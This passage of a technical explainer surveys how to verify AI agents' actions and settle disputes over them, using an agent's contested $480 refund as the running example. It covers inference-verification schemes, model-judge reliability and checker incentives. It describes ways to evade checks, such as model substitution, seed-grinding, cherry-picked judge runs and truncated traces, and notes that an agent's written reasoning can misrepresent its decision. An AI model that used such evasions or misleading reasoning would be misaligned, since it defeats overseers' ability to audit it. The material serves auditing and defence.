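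Anchuri and colleagues point out that, in general, checking a single path reveals one altered neuron in a layer of *N* with probability at most 1/*N*. With 4,096 neurons, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change, and the proofs would total tens of gigabytes. Protecting language models against arbitrary cheating in this way remains an open problem.

A low *p* matters less when the provider cheats often. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of exposing a false response. If the provider cheats on every call, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it cheats only on record 42, the chance is 1%, because only the check on that record can expose it.

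A passed check on record 42 would then give the shop owner very little evidence that the response was genuine. An owner who thought there was a 10% chance that the response was false should lower that estimate only to 9.9%. Sampling works well against a provider that routinely runs a cheaper model, because the provider has to do so on many calls to save much money, but a single altered refund doesn't create a pattern across many calls for sampling to detect.

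### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, does rerun the agreed model, but on the recorded text. It relies on how most software chooses a token, which is to add a random number to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. A checker using the same seed should nearly always pick the same token.

Let *z* be the checker's logits, *g* the random numbers and *T* the temperature. If the trace contains token *r* and the checker's calculation favors token *c*, the score is

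[*z*(*c*) + *Tg*(*c*)] − [*z*(*r*) + *Tg*(*r*)].

The score is zero if the tokens match. Suppose the temperature is 1 and record 42 contains a refund request. In the checker's run, the refusal has a logit of 3.0 and a random number of 0.5, while the refund has 1.0 and 0.4. Adding each pair gives totals of 3.5 and 1.4, so the score is the difference, 2.1. Rounding in a 16-bit format typically shifts the gap between two tokens by less than 0.1, so it is very unlikely to explain this score. If the totals had been 2.51 and 2.50, an honest run could have produced either token.

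A single token can therefore expose a crude forgery, but compression is harder to detect. A slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, and each match scores zero. Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware. For Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about 300 tokens to detect weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly, with at most 1% false alarms. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a compressed cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens.

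Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. For a larger Qwen model, differences between honest runs on two GPU types masked an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The researchers could detect the increase again after giving more weight to rare, large gaps.

A refund request might be only 50 tokens long, too short to show whether the provider had compressed the model. The shop owner could pool it with other responses, but the test would then cover the whole batch. A bad result would make it likely that the provider often used a compressed model, but wouldn't show that it used one for record 42.

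The checker needs the weights, the seed and the code that chooses tokens. For a closed model, normally only the AI company has all three. The company might want to test its own service to catch bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

If the provider chooses the seed, it can try different seeds until the model requests a refund. If each seed has a 5% chance of producing a refund request, 14 attempts give the provider a better than even chance of getting one. The recorded response would then pass the test, because the agreed model does produce it with that seed. The shop owner could prevent this by choosing the seed before the session.

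At temperature zero the checker doesn't need a seed, so anyone with the weights can test a service by sending it questions. But a dishonest provider could run the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. Without a shared seed, the checker can also measure the probability the agreed model assigns to the recorded tokens. This method needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some changes, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

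Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares the model's internal values. The provider saves a few numbers for each token, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression. This version needs no seed, but like other fingerprints of this kind, it can't detect a response the provider wrote by hand.

### Why checking can be faster than generating

A model has to generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the previous ones. A checker already has all the tokens, so it can feed the input and the response to the model together and compute the scores at every position in parallel.

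This check requires about as much arithmetic as generation but far less reading from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. To generate 128 tokens for one customer, the GPU has to read those 14 gigabytes 128 times, or 1.8 terabytes in total. The checker's GPU can do the check by reading the 14 gigabytes once.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *VeriLLM* to check responses in a network of independent computers. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 512-token input and a 128-token response, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the check took 33. They put the overhead at about 1%, but these timings give 2.6%, and each additional verifier adds to the total work.

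Most checkers should expect smaller savings. A busy server reads the weights once for many customers' tokens, so it spends less time per token reading memory than a server with one customer. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that parallel processing gives three to five times the throughput, which means a check takes a fifth to a third of the server time needed to generate the same tokens.

The advantage nearly disappears for record 42. An agent's input can contain thousands of tokens, while the tool call may contain only 50. The provider also processed the input in parallel, and may have reused stored results from earlier calls in the session. A checker without those stored results could easily do more work than the provider did.

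VeriLLM compares the model's internal values and allows for differences between machines. One of its rules allows at most 5% of the numbers to differ in their exponent, the part that gives the order of magnitude. When the provider used a compressed model, about 17% did. In an honest comparison between an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple chip, the smallest sample came close to 5%, so the limit leaves little margin for chance variation. The final verdict also depends on most of the network's verifiers being honest.

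DiFR and VeriLLM make re-execution less sensitive to noise and reduce the computation it takes, but someone with the weights still has to run the model on the entire input and response.

### Making every honest run identical

Checkers wouldn't need tolerances if honest runs always gave exactly the same result. Arun and colleagues achieve this for Verde, even across different types of GPU, by always adding the terms within each sum of a matrix multiplication in the same order. Their software still computes different sums in parallel.

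The slowdown depends on the hardware. Responses from a Llama model with a billion parameters took 58% longer on an A100 GPU and 218% longer on the older T4. The software also supports only FP32 arithmetic and models that run on a single GPU.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) also fix the hardware. They work for Eigen Labs, the company that developed the system. Every run of a request has to use the same GPU type, driver, software and seed. Two machines with H100 GPUs gave identical results in all 10,000 test runs, but no results matched between an A100 and an H100.

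On fixed hardware, the matrix multiplication routines ran at 95% to 98% of their normal speed. That figure doesn't measure the whole service under load, but it suggests that exact results can take much less compute when they don't have to match across different hardware.

An EigenAI dispute works as follows:

1. The provider publishes the request and response in encrypted form, with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.
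2. Anyone can challenge the result during a fixed period.
3. Members of a committee decrypt the request inside trusted execution environments and rerun it.
4. Each member compares the new response with the published one, byte by byte.
5. The provider loses its bond unless at least two-thirds of the committee finds a match.

This makes disputes simple because nobody has to set a threshold, and an attacker can't hide changes within one. Near-tied tokens don't cause mismatches either, because every honest run breaks the tie the same way. For record 42, a match would show that the agreed model produces this exact response from the recorded input and seed. That would rule out an edited response, and if a substitute model was used, it produced the same text.

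This approach limits the choice of hardware. A provider with several types of GPU needs a separate group of verifiers for each, and somebody has to keep the old GPUs and drivers working for as long as customers can file disputes. Even identical machines can produce different results if one is faulty. Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to bad memory and fixed them by turning on error correction. Without error correction, an honest provider could lose its bond because of a memory fault.

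Closed models are a bigger obstacle because, as with TAO, the verifiers need the weights. But for an agent that approves large payments with an open model, an exact answer seems worth running a few percent slower.

EigenAI doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated attempts. The client sets the seed in a signed request, but in the refund case the client would be the agent's provider, not the shop owner. The provider could send the same request with several seeds and put the response it prefers in the trace.

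### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can vouch for a response as soon as the model produces it, so nobody has to run the model again. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, describe a system for NVIDIA's H100 GPUs:

1. The user encrypts the query so that only the protected area can read it.
2. The program in the protected area decrypts the query and runs the model.
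3. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains hashes of the query and the response and identifies the program.
4. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and checks that the program is on a list of approved ones.

The weights can stay secret, so this also works for closed models if the AI company offers it. An attestation that covers record 42 would be strong evidence that an approved program gave this response to this input. The program would also have to check a hash of the weights when it loads them, because otherwise someone could run the approved program with a different model.

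All of this depends on the manufacturer and on the hardware's protection being intact. Chan and colleagues mention Foreshadow and Spectre, two attacks that got around the isolation in earlier processors. Someone who extracted the signing key could produce a valid attestation for any response.

The system therefore adds two safeguards. Anyone can challenge a response for a limited time, and the two sides then use bisection to search for the disputed operation. A smart contract occasionally picks a response at random, and the provider must supply a full cryptographic proof for it. With these safeguards, the system relies on the manufacturer and at least one honest challenger.

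Both safeguards are weaker than they appear. A challenger has to reproduce the response exactly, so the system still needs deterministic inference. The challenger also needs the query, which is encrypted, so in most cases only the user could challenge a response. The contract selects fewer than 1% of batches and picks one response from each to be proved. With 100 responses in a batch, fewer than one in 10,000 would get a proof, so record 42 would almost certainly not have one.

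Chan and colleagues estimate that the protected mode makes responses about 15% slower. They work for DGrid AI, which develops such systems, and tested their design in simulations.

### Fingerprinting the service

A customer whose provider offers no weights, seeds or attestations can still test which model is responding by asking it questions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". This works because models favor certain numbers, and the favorites differ between models. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.

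Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages. The pattern of a model's answers is a fingerprint that a customer can compare with one from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With 16 combinations, both rates rose to 9.5%, but the test required only 240 one-word answers and cost a few cents at most.

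These error rates are too high for a failed test to justify an accusation. If one in ten services ran the wrong model, a service that failed the test using all 40 combinations would have a 59% chance of being one of them. The experiment also used only entirely different models as the false ones, so the rates don't show how well the test detects a compressed copy of the correct model.

Fingerprints can still show which services to examine more closely. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Bruckner also cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial Llama services deviated from the published weights. Such deviations can have innocent causes, such as an update or compression that the customer had agreed to.

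A dishonest provider could recognize the questions and send them to the right model. Rewording them should make this harder, but Bruckner hasn't tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. The test also excludes models that always reason before they answer, so it can't check an agent built on one of them.

Fingerprinting tests the service only as it is when the test is run, which is its main limitation for the shop owner. If the owner runs the test a month after the refund, the provider may have changed models, so the result wouldn't show whether the right model produced record 42. Regular tests before and after the refund would make long-term substitution less likely, but they couldn't show which model handled a particular call.

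### Comparing the tests

None of these tests can detect whether a provider ran the agreed model several times and kept the response it preferred. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this if the checker can reproduce the choice of tokens. Otherwise, the shop owner needs a complete record of the provider's requests, for example from the AI company.

| Test | What someone recomputes | What it requires | Cost | Evidence about record 42 |
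|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled openings | One neuron per layer on each path | Commitments to the weights and activations, and the activations themselves | 18 milliseconds and 3.4 megabytes for one path | Strong against a very different model, very weak against a targeted change |
| DiFR | The whole model, in parallel | Weights, seed and sampling code | A fifth to a third of generating the same tokens | Strong against a very unlikely token, weak against compression |
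| VeriLLM | The whole model, in parallel | Weights, recorded internal values and a mostly honest network | 2.6% of the generation time in one test, for each check | Fairly strong against a compressed model |
| Verde's fixed order of additions | The whole model | Weights, FP32 and a single GPU | 58–218% more time for every response, plus the rerun | Very strong if the responses match exactly |
| EigenAI | The whole model | Weights, the same GPU type and software, and a mostly honest committee | Matrix routines 2–5% slower, plus the rerun | Very strong if the responses match exactly |
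| Trusted hardware | Nothing, unless someone objects | An attestation from the time of the call | About 15% more time for every response | Strong if nobody has broken the hardware |
| Fingerprinting | Nothing from the original call | Access to the service and a trusted copy of the model | 240 one-word answers | Very weak |

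## Disputes that need interpretation

Suppose instead that the harness in the refund case correctly marked the order "not eligible", and no manager approved a waiver. But earlier in the session, the customer wrote that a shop employee had promised an exception on the phone. Under the shop's agreement with the provider, the agent should honor promises employees make to customers. The agent paid the $480, and the shop owner objected. The employee remembers the call but says her exact words were "we can usually sort something out".

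A predicate can confirm that the customer mentioned a promise, but not whether the employee's words amounted to one or whether the agent should have asked the shop before paying. Someone has to interpret the agreement and decide whom to believe. Disputes over whether work was good enough, or whether a customer who wrote "sounds fine" had consented to a charge, need the same kind of judgment.

### A valid proof and a satisfied contract

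Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes a procedure for such cases, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. It is one individual's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, and Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would keep the list of approved arbitrators. Stone argues that a chain of signed records can prove what an agent did, but not that this satisfied the contract. The protocol therefore divides disputes into two classes:

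| Class | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic | A broken hash chain, an expired permission, an action outside a machine-readable limit | A program |
| Semantic | Poor quality, ambiguous instructions, work that meets the specification but is useless to the buyer | Arbitrators |

In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a buyer who meant Portland, Oregon. Every record is in order, but the instruction said only "Portland". The arbitrators return $175 to the buyer and leave $75 with the seller, because the buyer's ambiguous instruction partly caused the mistake. The records don't determine that exact split, and another panel could reasonably have divided the money equally.

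The wording of a contract largely determines which class a dispute falls into. If the shop had allowed exceptions only with a manager's waiver in the trace, a program could have flagged the refund as a violation, whatever the employee had said. Stone wants every purchase to come with checks that a program can run, and lets the parties mark a requirement as needing human review. According to the draft, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on ambiguous specifications, but Stone cites no specific data for this.

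The draft covers only transactions between US businesses, so a refund to a consumer would fall outside it.

### Arbitrators, token holders and jurors

A named human arbitrator could handle the refund dispute as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, the shop and the provider name an arbitrator in their contract and agree on what the arbitrator may award.
2. The shop owner files a complaint, and the provider hands over the trace. The arbitrator, or an expert, checks it against the published hashes.
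3. The arbitrator questions the employee and the customer.
4. The arbitrator decides what the agreement required and explains the decision in writing.
5. Whoever holds the provider's bond pays what the arbitrator has awarded.

The main advantage of using an arbitrator is that they can ask questions. The trace contains only the customer's account of the phone call, but the arbitrator can also hear the employee's. The main disadvantage is that a few hours of a professional's time can cost more than the $480 in dispute.

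Stone would therefore reserve human panels for transactions above $1,000 and leave smaller ones to panels of AI models. The software picks the arbitrators at random, so neither side can choose a friendly one. A human panel has 24 hours to decide, and a model panel has four. Either side can appeal once, to five new arbitrators. The draft is inconsistent about what happens when a panel misses its deadline. The buyer gets a refund in one table, but the recommendation in the text is to keep the money on hold and appoint other arbitrators.

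UMA, a blockchain protocol, lets the holders of its token decide disputes by vote. They vote if someone disputes an answer during its challenge period, and people with more tokens have more votes (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

UMA settles disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events. In one market, with over $200 million in total trading volume, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Traders disagreed about the answer after he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the same photographs, so the dispute was over the meaning of "suit". UMA's token holders decided on "No". Traders complained that too few people controlled the vote, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

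A token vote would be a poor way to settle the refund dispute. The voters couldn't question the employee, and the shop would have to show a customer's private messages to many strangers.

Kleros settles disputes with small juries drawn at random from people who have deposited its token. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the losing side can appeal to a larger jury. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposit. This gives jurors a reason to read the evidence carefully, but also to vote for what they expect the others to choose, even if they disagree.

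### A model judge agreed in advance

*RFC*, a 2026 proposal on a forum for Ethereum developers, would let a language model decide. Before the work begins, both sides sign a document that fixes

- the requirements, as questions that a model can answer,
- the model, its version and the exact prompts,
- the number of runs and the method for combining them,
- the evidence that each side may submit,
- who wins if the answer is unclear, and
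- what happens to the money under each result.

In the refund dispute, one question could be "Did an employee promise this customer an exception?" Because running the judge takes little compute, each side could try it before filing a dispute, and they might settle after seeing the likely result.

In the first version, each run returned a verdict and a confidence score, and a score below 0.7 triggered the default rule. A commenter showed that the rules didn't specify how to combine the scores of several runs, and that the choice could change the outcome. If five runs return 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69, the mean is 0.81 but the median is 0.69. In the commenter's example, a program that used the mean would pay the seller, while one that used the median would refund the buyer, even though the model's responses were identical.

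The September 2026 revision does not use confidence scores. If the judges disagree, the case counts as unresolved and the default rule applies. The parties should negotiate that rule as carefully as the price, since it will determine the outcome of many difficult cases.

Another commenter asked what would stop whoever runs the judge from running it 20 times and submitting the five most convenient responses. If each run has a 20% chance of favoring the provider, five runs submitted without selection would produce a majority for the provider 6% of the time. With 20 runs to choose from, the provider would need only three favorable ones for a majority, and it would get them 79% of the time.

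The proposal is to number the permitted runs in advance and have the model's host sign a receipt for each. But the host could still sign two responses for the same number, so it also has to refuse a second run. Extra runs would be pointless with an open model on a system that always gives the same output for the same input.

In a long contract, the AI company may also retire the agreed model before a dispute arises. The parties need to name a replacement in advance, and they can't know whether it would decide the case as the original would have.

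### How often models agree with token holders

Wen and colleagues tested whether models would reach the same decisions as UMA. They found 558 disputed markets among about 140,000 on Polymarket, and used the 259 that had a final result. Five models with web search read each market's rules and answered three times. The majority answer counted:

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
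|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Consistency was a poor guide to agreement. GPT-4o Search Preview repeated itself far more often than GPT-4o but matched fewer of UMA's decisions.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would do as independent judges. The prompt told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing prevented them from finding later reports of the result. Wen and colleagues don't report how many disputes ended in "No". If most did, a model could score well by nearly always giving that answer. The figures also measure agreement with UMA's decisions rather than correctness, so a model that matched a bad decision by the token holders got credit for it.

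The same study also tested whether four models could predict from a market's rules if anyone would dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shop therefore shouldn't expect a model to find every clause in a draft contract that could later cause a dispute.

### What the judge gets to read

A judge that sees only the customer's request and the agent's final reply will miss many improper actions. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and Mohammadi then created 300 faulty versions by changing one step in each, such as skipping the eligibility check. In 200 of them, the final reply was identical to the original.

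A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that received only requests and replies flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions of the same cases just as often. The text it received was identical for both versions, so it had no way to tell them apart. When the same model received every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

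Even this result isn't strong enough to justify automatic penalties. With 100 correct runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If one session in 20 were faulty, nearly half of the flagged sessions could be false alarms.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking what the agent told the customer. In 50 runs, Mohammadi had added one of four invented statements to the reply, such as that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of these statements in all eight runs where it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It also did worse on faults that Mohammadi hadn't planted. When the Qwen model ran the refund desk itself, a rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 sessions, and the judge flagged only six of those 13. Larger models may do better on both tests, but no model can find a fault that doesn't show in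 the text it reads.

Providers often shorten long traces, and this also changes verdicts. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave seven models about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first with the full trace and then with parts hidden. They counted how many of the originally correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared:

| What the judge could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost |
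|---|---|
| The individual operations within a larger action | 31.0% |
| The work of a sub-agent, except its result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a short marker | 20.3% |

The last row doesn't cover written summaries, which might preserve more of the evidence or introduce new errors.

When individual operations were hidden, the judges' instructions affected how they failed. Judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of these cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to list their evidence were wrong in 10.6% and gave no verdict in 24.0%. For monitoring, a missing verdict is safer than a wrong one. In a dispute, however, a missing verdict triggers the default rule, so a provider that benefits from that rule has a reason to submit a shortened trace.

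Restoring the hidden records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, asking the models again with the same shortened trace recovered 22% to 33%, so some of the loss came from ordinary variation between runs. Restoring the tool names without the arguments and results recovered 34% to 54%. A contract that provides for a model judge should require the full trace.

### What a majority of runs gains

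Like the agent's model, a model judge can give different answers to the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a question's runs differed from the majority choice. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the differences may reflect a preference for whichever came first. A dispute procedure should at least present the parties' statements in both orders.

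The comparisons were deliberately close, as disputes tend to be. A commenter on *RFC* who had used a model judge for a delivery contract reported that about 4% of verdicts changed on a rerun, all in borderline cases.

The usual remedy is to take the majority of several runs. If each run is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 94%.

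This is the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. But a judge that is right 80% of the time may find the same disputes difficult in every run:

| How one run reaches 80% | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| 80% accuracy on every dispute | 94% |
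| 95% accuracy on four-fifths of disputes, 20% on the rest | 81% |
| Always right on four-fifths, always wrong on the rest | 80% |

In the second row, taking the majority of five runs adds almost nothing to overall accuracy and lowers accuracy in the difficult cases from 20% for a single run to 6%. If the employee's vague words mislead the judge in most runs, more runs will mostly make the wrong verdict look more certain.

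Mohammadi's results show this effect. Taking the majority of three runs tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented statements, and all three runs missed 32 of those 42.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right on about 94% of the 1,000 questions in the main set. It was right on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

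Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more models with the same overlap could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. People's errors on these questions overlapped less, with a score of 5.8 on the same measure, which is an argument for human juries. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models, which were worth 3.5 independent judges, and found that varying the prompt style or the model family didn't eliminate the shared errors.

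### Who checks the judge

A shop owner who distrusts the model judge could ask a second model to review the verdict, but then someone has to check the second model. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) ran into this regress in a small experiment on computer programs. Three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero gave identical verdicts, so they amounted to one vote. They rejected 51 of 100 programs that were supposed to be correct. Some of the rejected programs did contain errors that the standard tests had missed, so the tests weren't a reliable check on the judge. A person had to go through the judge's complaints, and no one else reviewed that person's decisions.

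Kadaboina proposes having a program check the record behind a judgment instead of the judgment itself. If the judge's ruling quotes the customer's message and a clause of the agreement, a program can check that both quotations are genuine. It would still be a matter of opinion whether "we can usually sort something out" is a promise.

Making the judge reproducible doesn't remove the need for that opinion either. With an open model, fixed hardware and a fixed seed, everyone would get the same verdict, but it could be wrong. In practice, the regress ends where the parties have agreed to stop. Stone's protocol, for example, allows no second appeal. Human courts also have a last level of appeal, and its judges can be wrong too. People can check beforehand how often a judge agrees with careful human arbitrators on similar disputes, but none of the tests of model judges described here used a set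 of real disputes over agents' actions.

### What a trace shows about intent

The arbitrator may want to know why the agent paid. The shop owner might argue that the model used the alleged promise as an excuse to end a difficult conversation. If the trace contains reasoning such as "an employee promised an exception, so I should honor it", the provider will point to it. But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision and can be a justification after the fact. Misleading reasoning text can also sway model judges. Some traces contain no readable reasoning because harnesses such as Codex's receive it only in encrypted form.

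If the model is still available, new runs can provide better evidence. An auditor could repeat the decision many times with and without the customer's message about the promise. If the model paid in 80% of runs with the message and 2% without, the message clearly made the difference. The auditor would have to try other excuses to learn whether the model would have accepted just any excuse. None of these runs would show whether the customer was lying or what the employee had meant.

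A contract can avoid most questions about intent by regulating conduct. For example, it could require the agent to contact the shop before relying on a promise that isn't on file, and a program could then check whether it did. The shop's agreement has no such rule, so the arbitrator has to decide what a careful agent would have done with the information it had. The trace is good evidence for this because it shows that the agent had seen "return window closed", that it had only the customer's word for the promise, and whether it had a way to ask a manager. If the agent could have asked and didn't, the arbitrator can find it careless without knowing why the model chose to pay.

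## Who checks, who pays and how much cheating is deterred

An arbitrator, a rule check or a replay can settle a dispute over the $480 refund only after somebody objects. Objecting takes work and usually requires a bond, and most claims turn out to be true. A provider's risk of being challenged therefore depends largely on whether anyone has enough incentive to look for false claims.

### When a challenge pays

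Suppose a provider backs a claim with a bond *b*, and a challenger has to deposit a fraction γ of that amount to dispute it. Inspecting the claim costs *c*. The challenger wins *b* with probability *p* and otherwise loses γ*b*. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the expected profit as

*pb* − (1 − *p*)γ*b* − *c*.

Setting this to zero and dividing by *b* gives *p*(1 + γ) = γ + *c*/*b*, so the break-even point is

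*p** = (γ + *c*/*b*) / (1 + γ).

This assumes that the winner receives the provider's whole bond. UMA, the blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on disputes, pays successful challengers only a portion of it. If the winner gets half, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.5. With a $100 bond and a $10 inspection, the break-even points are:

| Challenger's bond | γ | Winner gets the whole bond | Winner gets half |
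|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| $50 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

A lower dispute bond encourages people to object when they are less sure. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a lower bond for valuable claims and for claims that few people watch, but it also makes frivolous challenges profitable. With a $10 bond and the whole $100 as the prize, a challenger who wins one dispute in five makes an average of $2 per dispute. In the other four, an honest provider has to produce evidence and wait while its money is tied up. A competitor who only wants to cause such delays pays $10 per dispute.

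Arbitration fees discourage some of this. In Recourse, Bindschaedler and colleagues' compensation protocol, whoever requests arbitration pays the fee, and the arbitration service Kleros reimburses the winner from the loser's deposit. The researchers rely on these rules but haven't tested them.

The shop owner has more to gain than a stranger, because winning also recovers the $480. With the same $100 prize, a $50 bond and $10 worth of time, objecting is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 60/630, or about 9.5%. Customers who have lost money are therefore the most likely challengers, but they usually watch only their own sessions.

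### The verifier's dilemma

A checker pays for every inspection, including those that find nothing. If inspections always reveal the truth, cost $10 each and earn a $100 prize for each false claim found, checking is profitable only when more than one claim in ten is false. Most providers probably make false claims much less often than that, so checking them would lose money. But if nobody checks, providers can cheat without being caught, and checking becomes profitable again once enough of them do.

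Teutsch and Reitwießner describe the verifier's dilemma facing the computers that confirm Ethereum's transactions, which lose time to their competitors if they verify a heavy computation and risk accepting an error if they don't. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) shows that honest claims and diligent checks are not a stable combination, even with only one party making claims and one checking them.

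Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate where such a contest settles. The payoffs in their two-player game are:

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gets *R* − *C*, provider loses *R* | Checker loses *C* |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker loses *L*, provider gains *U* | Nothing changes |

*C* is the cost of a check, *R* the provider's bond, *U* the provider's gain from an undetected false claim and *L* the checker's loss from missing one. In equilibrium both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behavior. If π is the share of false claims and α the share of claims checked, then

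π*R* − *C* = −π*L*, so π = *C* / (*R* + *L*),

(1 − α)*U* − α*R* = 0, so α = *U* / (*R* + *U*).

Suppose a provider can gain $480 from a false claim about a refund and has a $2,000 bond. A check costs $10, and the checker loses nothing by missing a false claim. The provider then makes false claims 0.5% of the time, and the checker inspects 19% of claims. Out of 10,000 claims, 50 are false and about 40 of those go undetected.

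Doubling the bond to $4,000 halves the number of false claims. Because checkers then have fewer to find, the share of claims they check falls to 11%, and about 22 false claims go undetected.

In this model, adding checkers raises the rate of false claims without changing the chance that at least one of them checks, since each relies on the others and they have to share the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten give the example of a rollup that holds $1 billion, where the rate of false claims is nearly six times as high with twelve checkers as with one. They recommend having as few checkers as possible, but more than one in case somebody goes offline. They also expect real systems to do better than the model predicts, because some people check out of principle or to protect their reputation.

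The dilemma is much milder when checking is cheap. If a program can test a trace against a rule for one cent instead of $10, the equilibrium rate of false claims falls to one in 200,000. Rerunning large models and having human experts read traces will stay expensive for longer. A cheap test also requires access to the trace, which providers usually keep private.

### Paying people to look

Truebit, a system for outsourced computation by Teutsch and Reitwießner, plants errors for checkers to find. The solver of each task commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer. A random draw then determines which one the solver presents, and in about one task in 1,000 it is the incorrect one. Checkers win a jackpot for reporting a planted error, which they can't tell from a real one.

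If a check costs $10 and a jackpot comes up once in 1,000 tasks, the jackpot has to pay each checker at least $10,000 to cover the cost of checking. Users fund the jackpot through a surcharge, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the price of the computation.

An attacker could try to drive honest checkers away by shrinking their rewards. To stop people from claiming a jackpot many times under different names, Truebit halves each winner's share with every additional challenge. Someone who files a hundred challenges against one planted error therefore reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. If the honest checkers then give up, the attacker can submit a false answer unopposed. Teutsch and Reitwießner advise checkers to keep picking tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of being missed by all of them.

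For AI agents, a planted error could be an invented session in which the agent issues a forbidden refund. The session would have to look real, or checkers would learn to recognize planted errors and report only those.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the jackpot and having several solvers each submit an answer, with a dispute if they disagree. Nobody can then take part without submitting an answer. This could work for replaying a trace, but not for rerunning a model that gives honest parties different answers.

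Another approach is to test the watchers. In *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025), a smart contract occasionally picks one of a rollup's watchers at random. That watcher must quickly submit the two hashes directly below the Merkle root that the rollup has just published. A watcher that hasn't processed the transactions can't do this and loses part of its deposit. In Lee's model, penalties below $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds are enough to keep all the watchers attentive.

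The same test would show much less about an agent's trace, because anyone with the 64 records can compute those two hashes without checking whether the refund was allowed. The test would have to require something that only a real check produces, such as an intermediate harness state that appears during a replay but not in the trace.

Penalties can keep watchers attentive, but they don't pay for the work. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that people will join such a scheme only if the average payment covers the cost of checking. A watcher who spends $10 checking each claim and has to report on 1% of them must be paid more than $1,000 per report.

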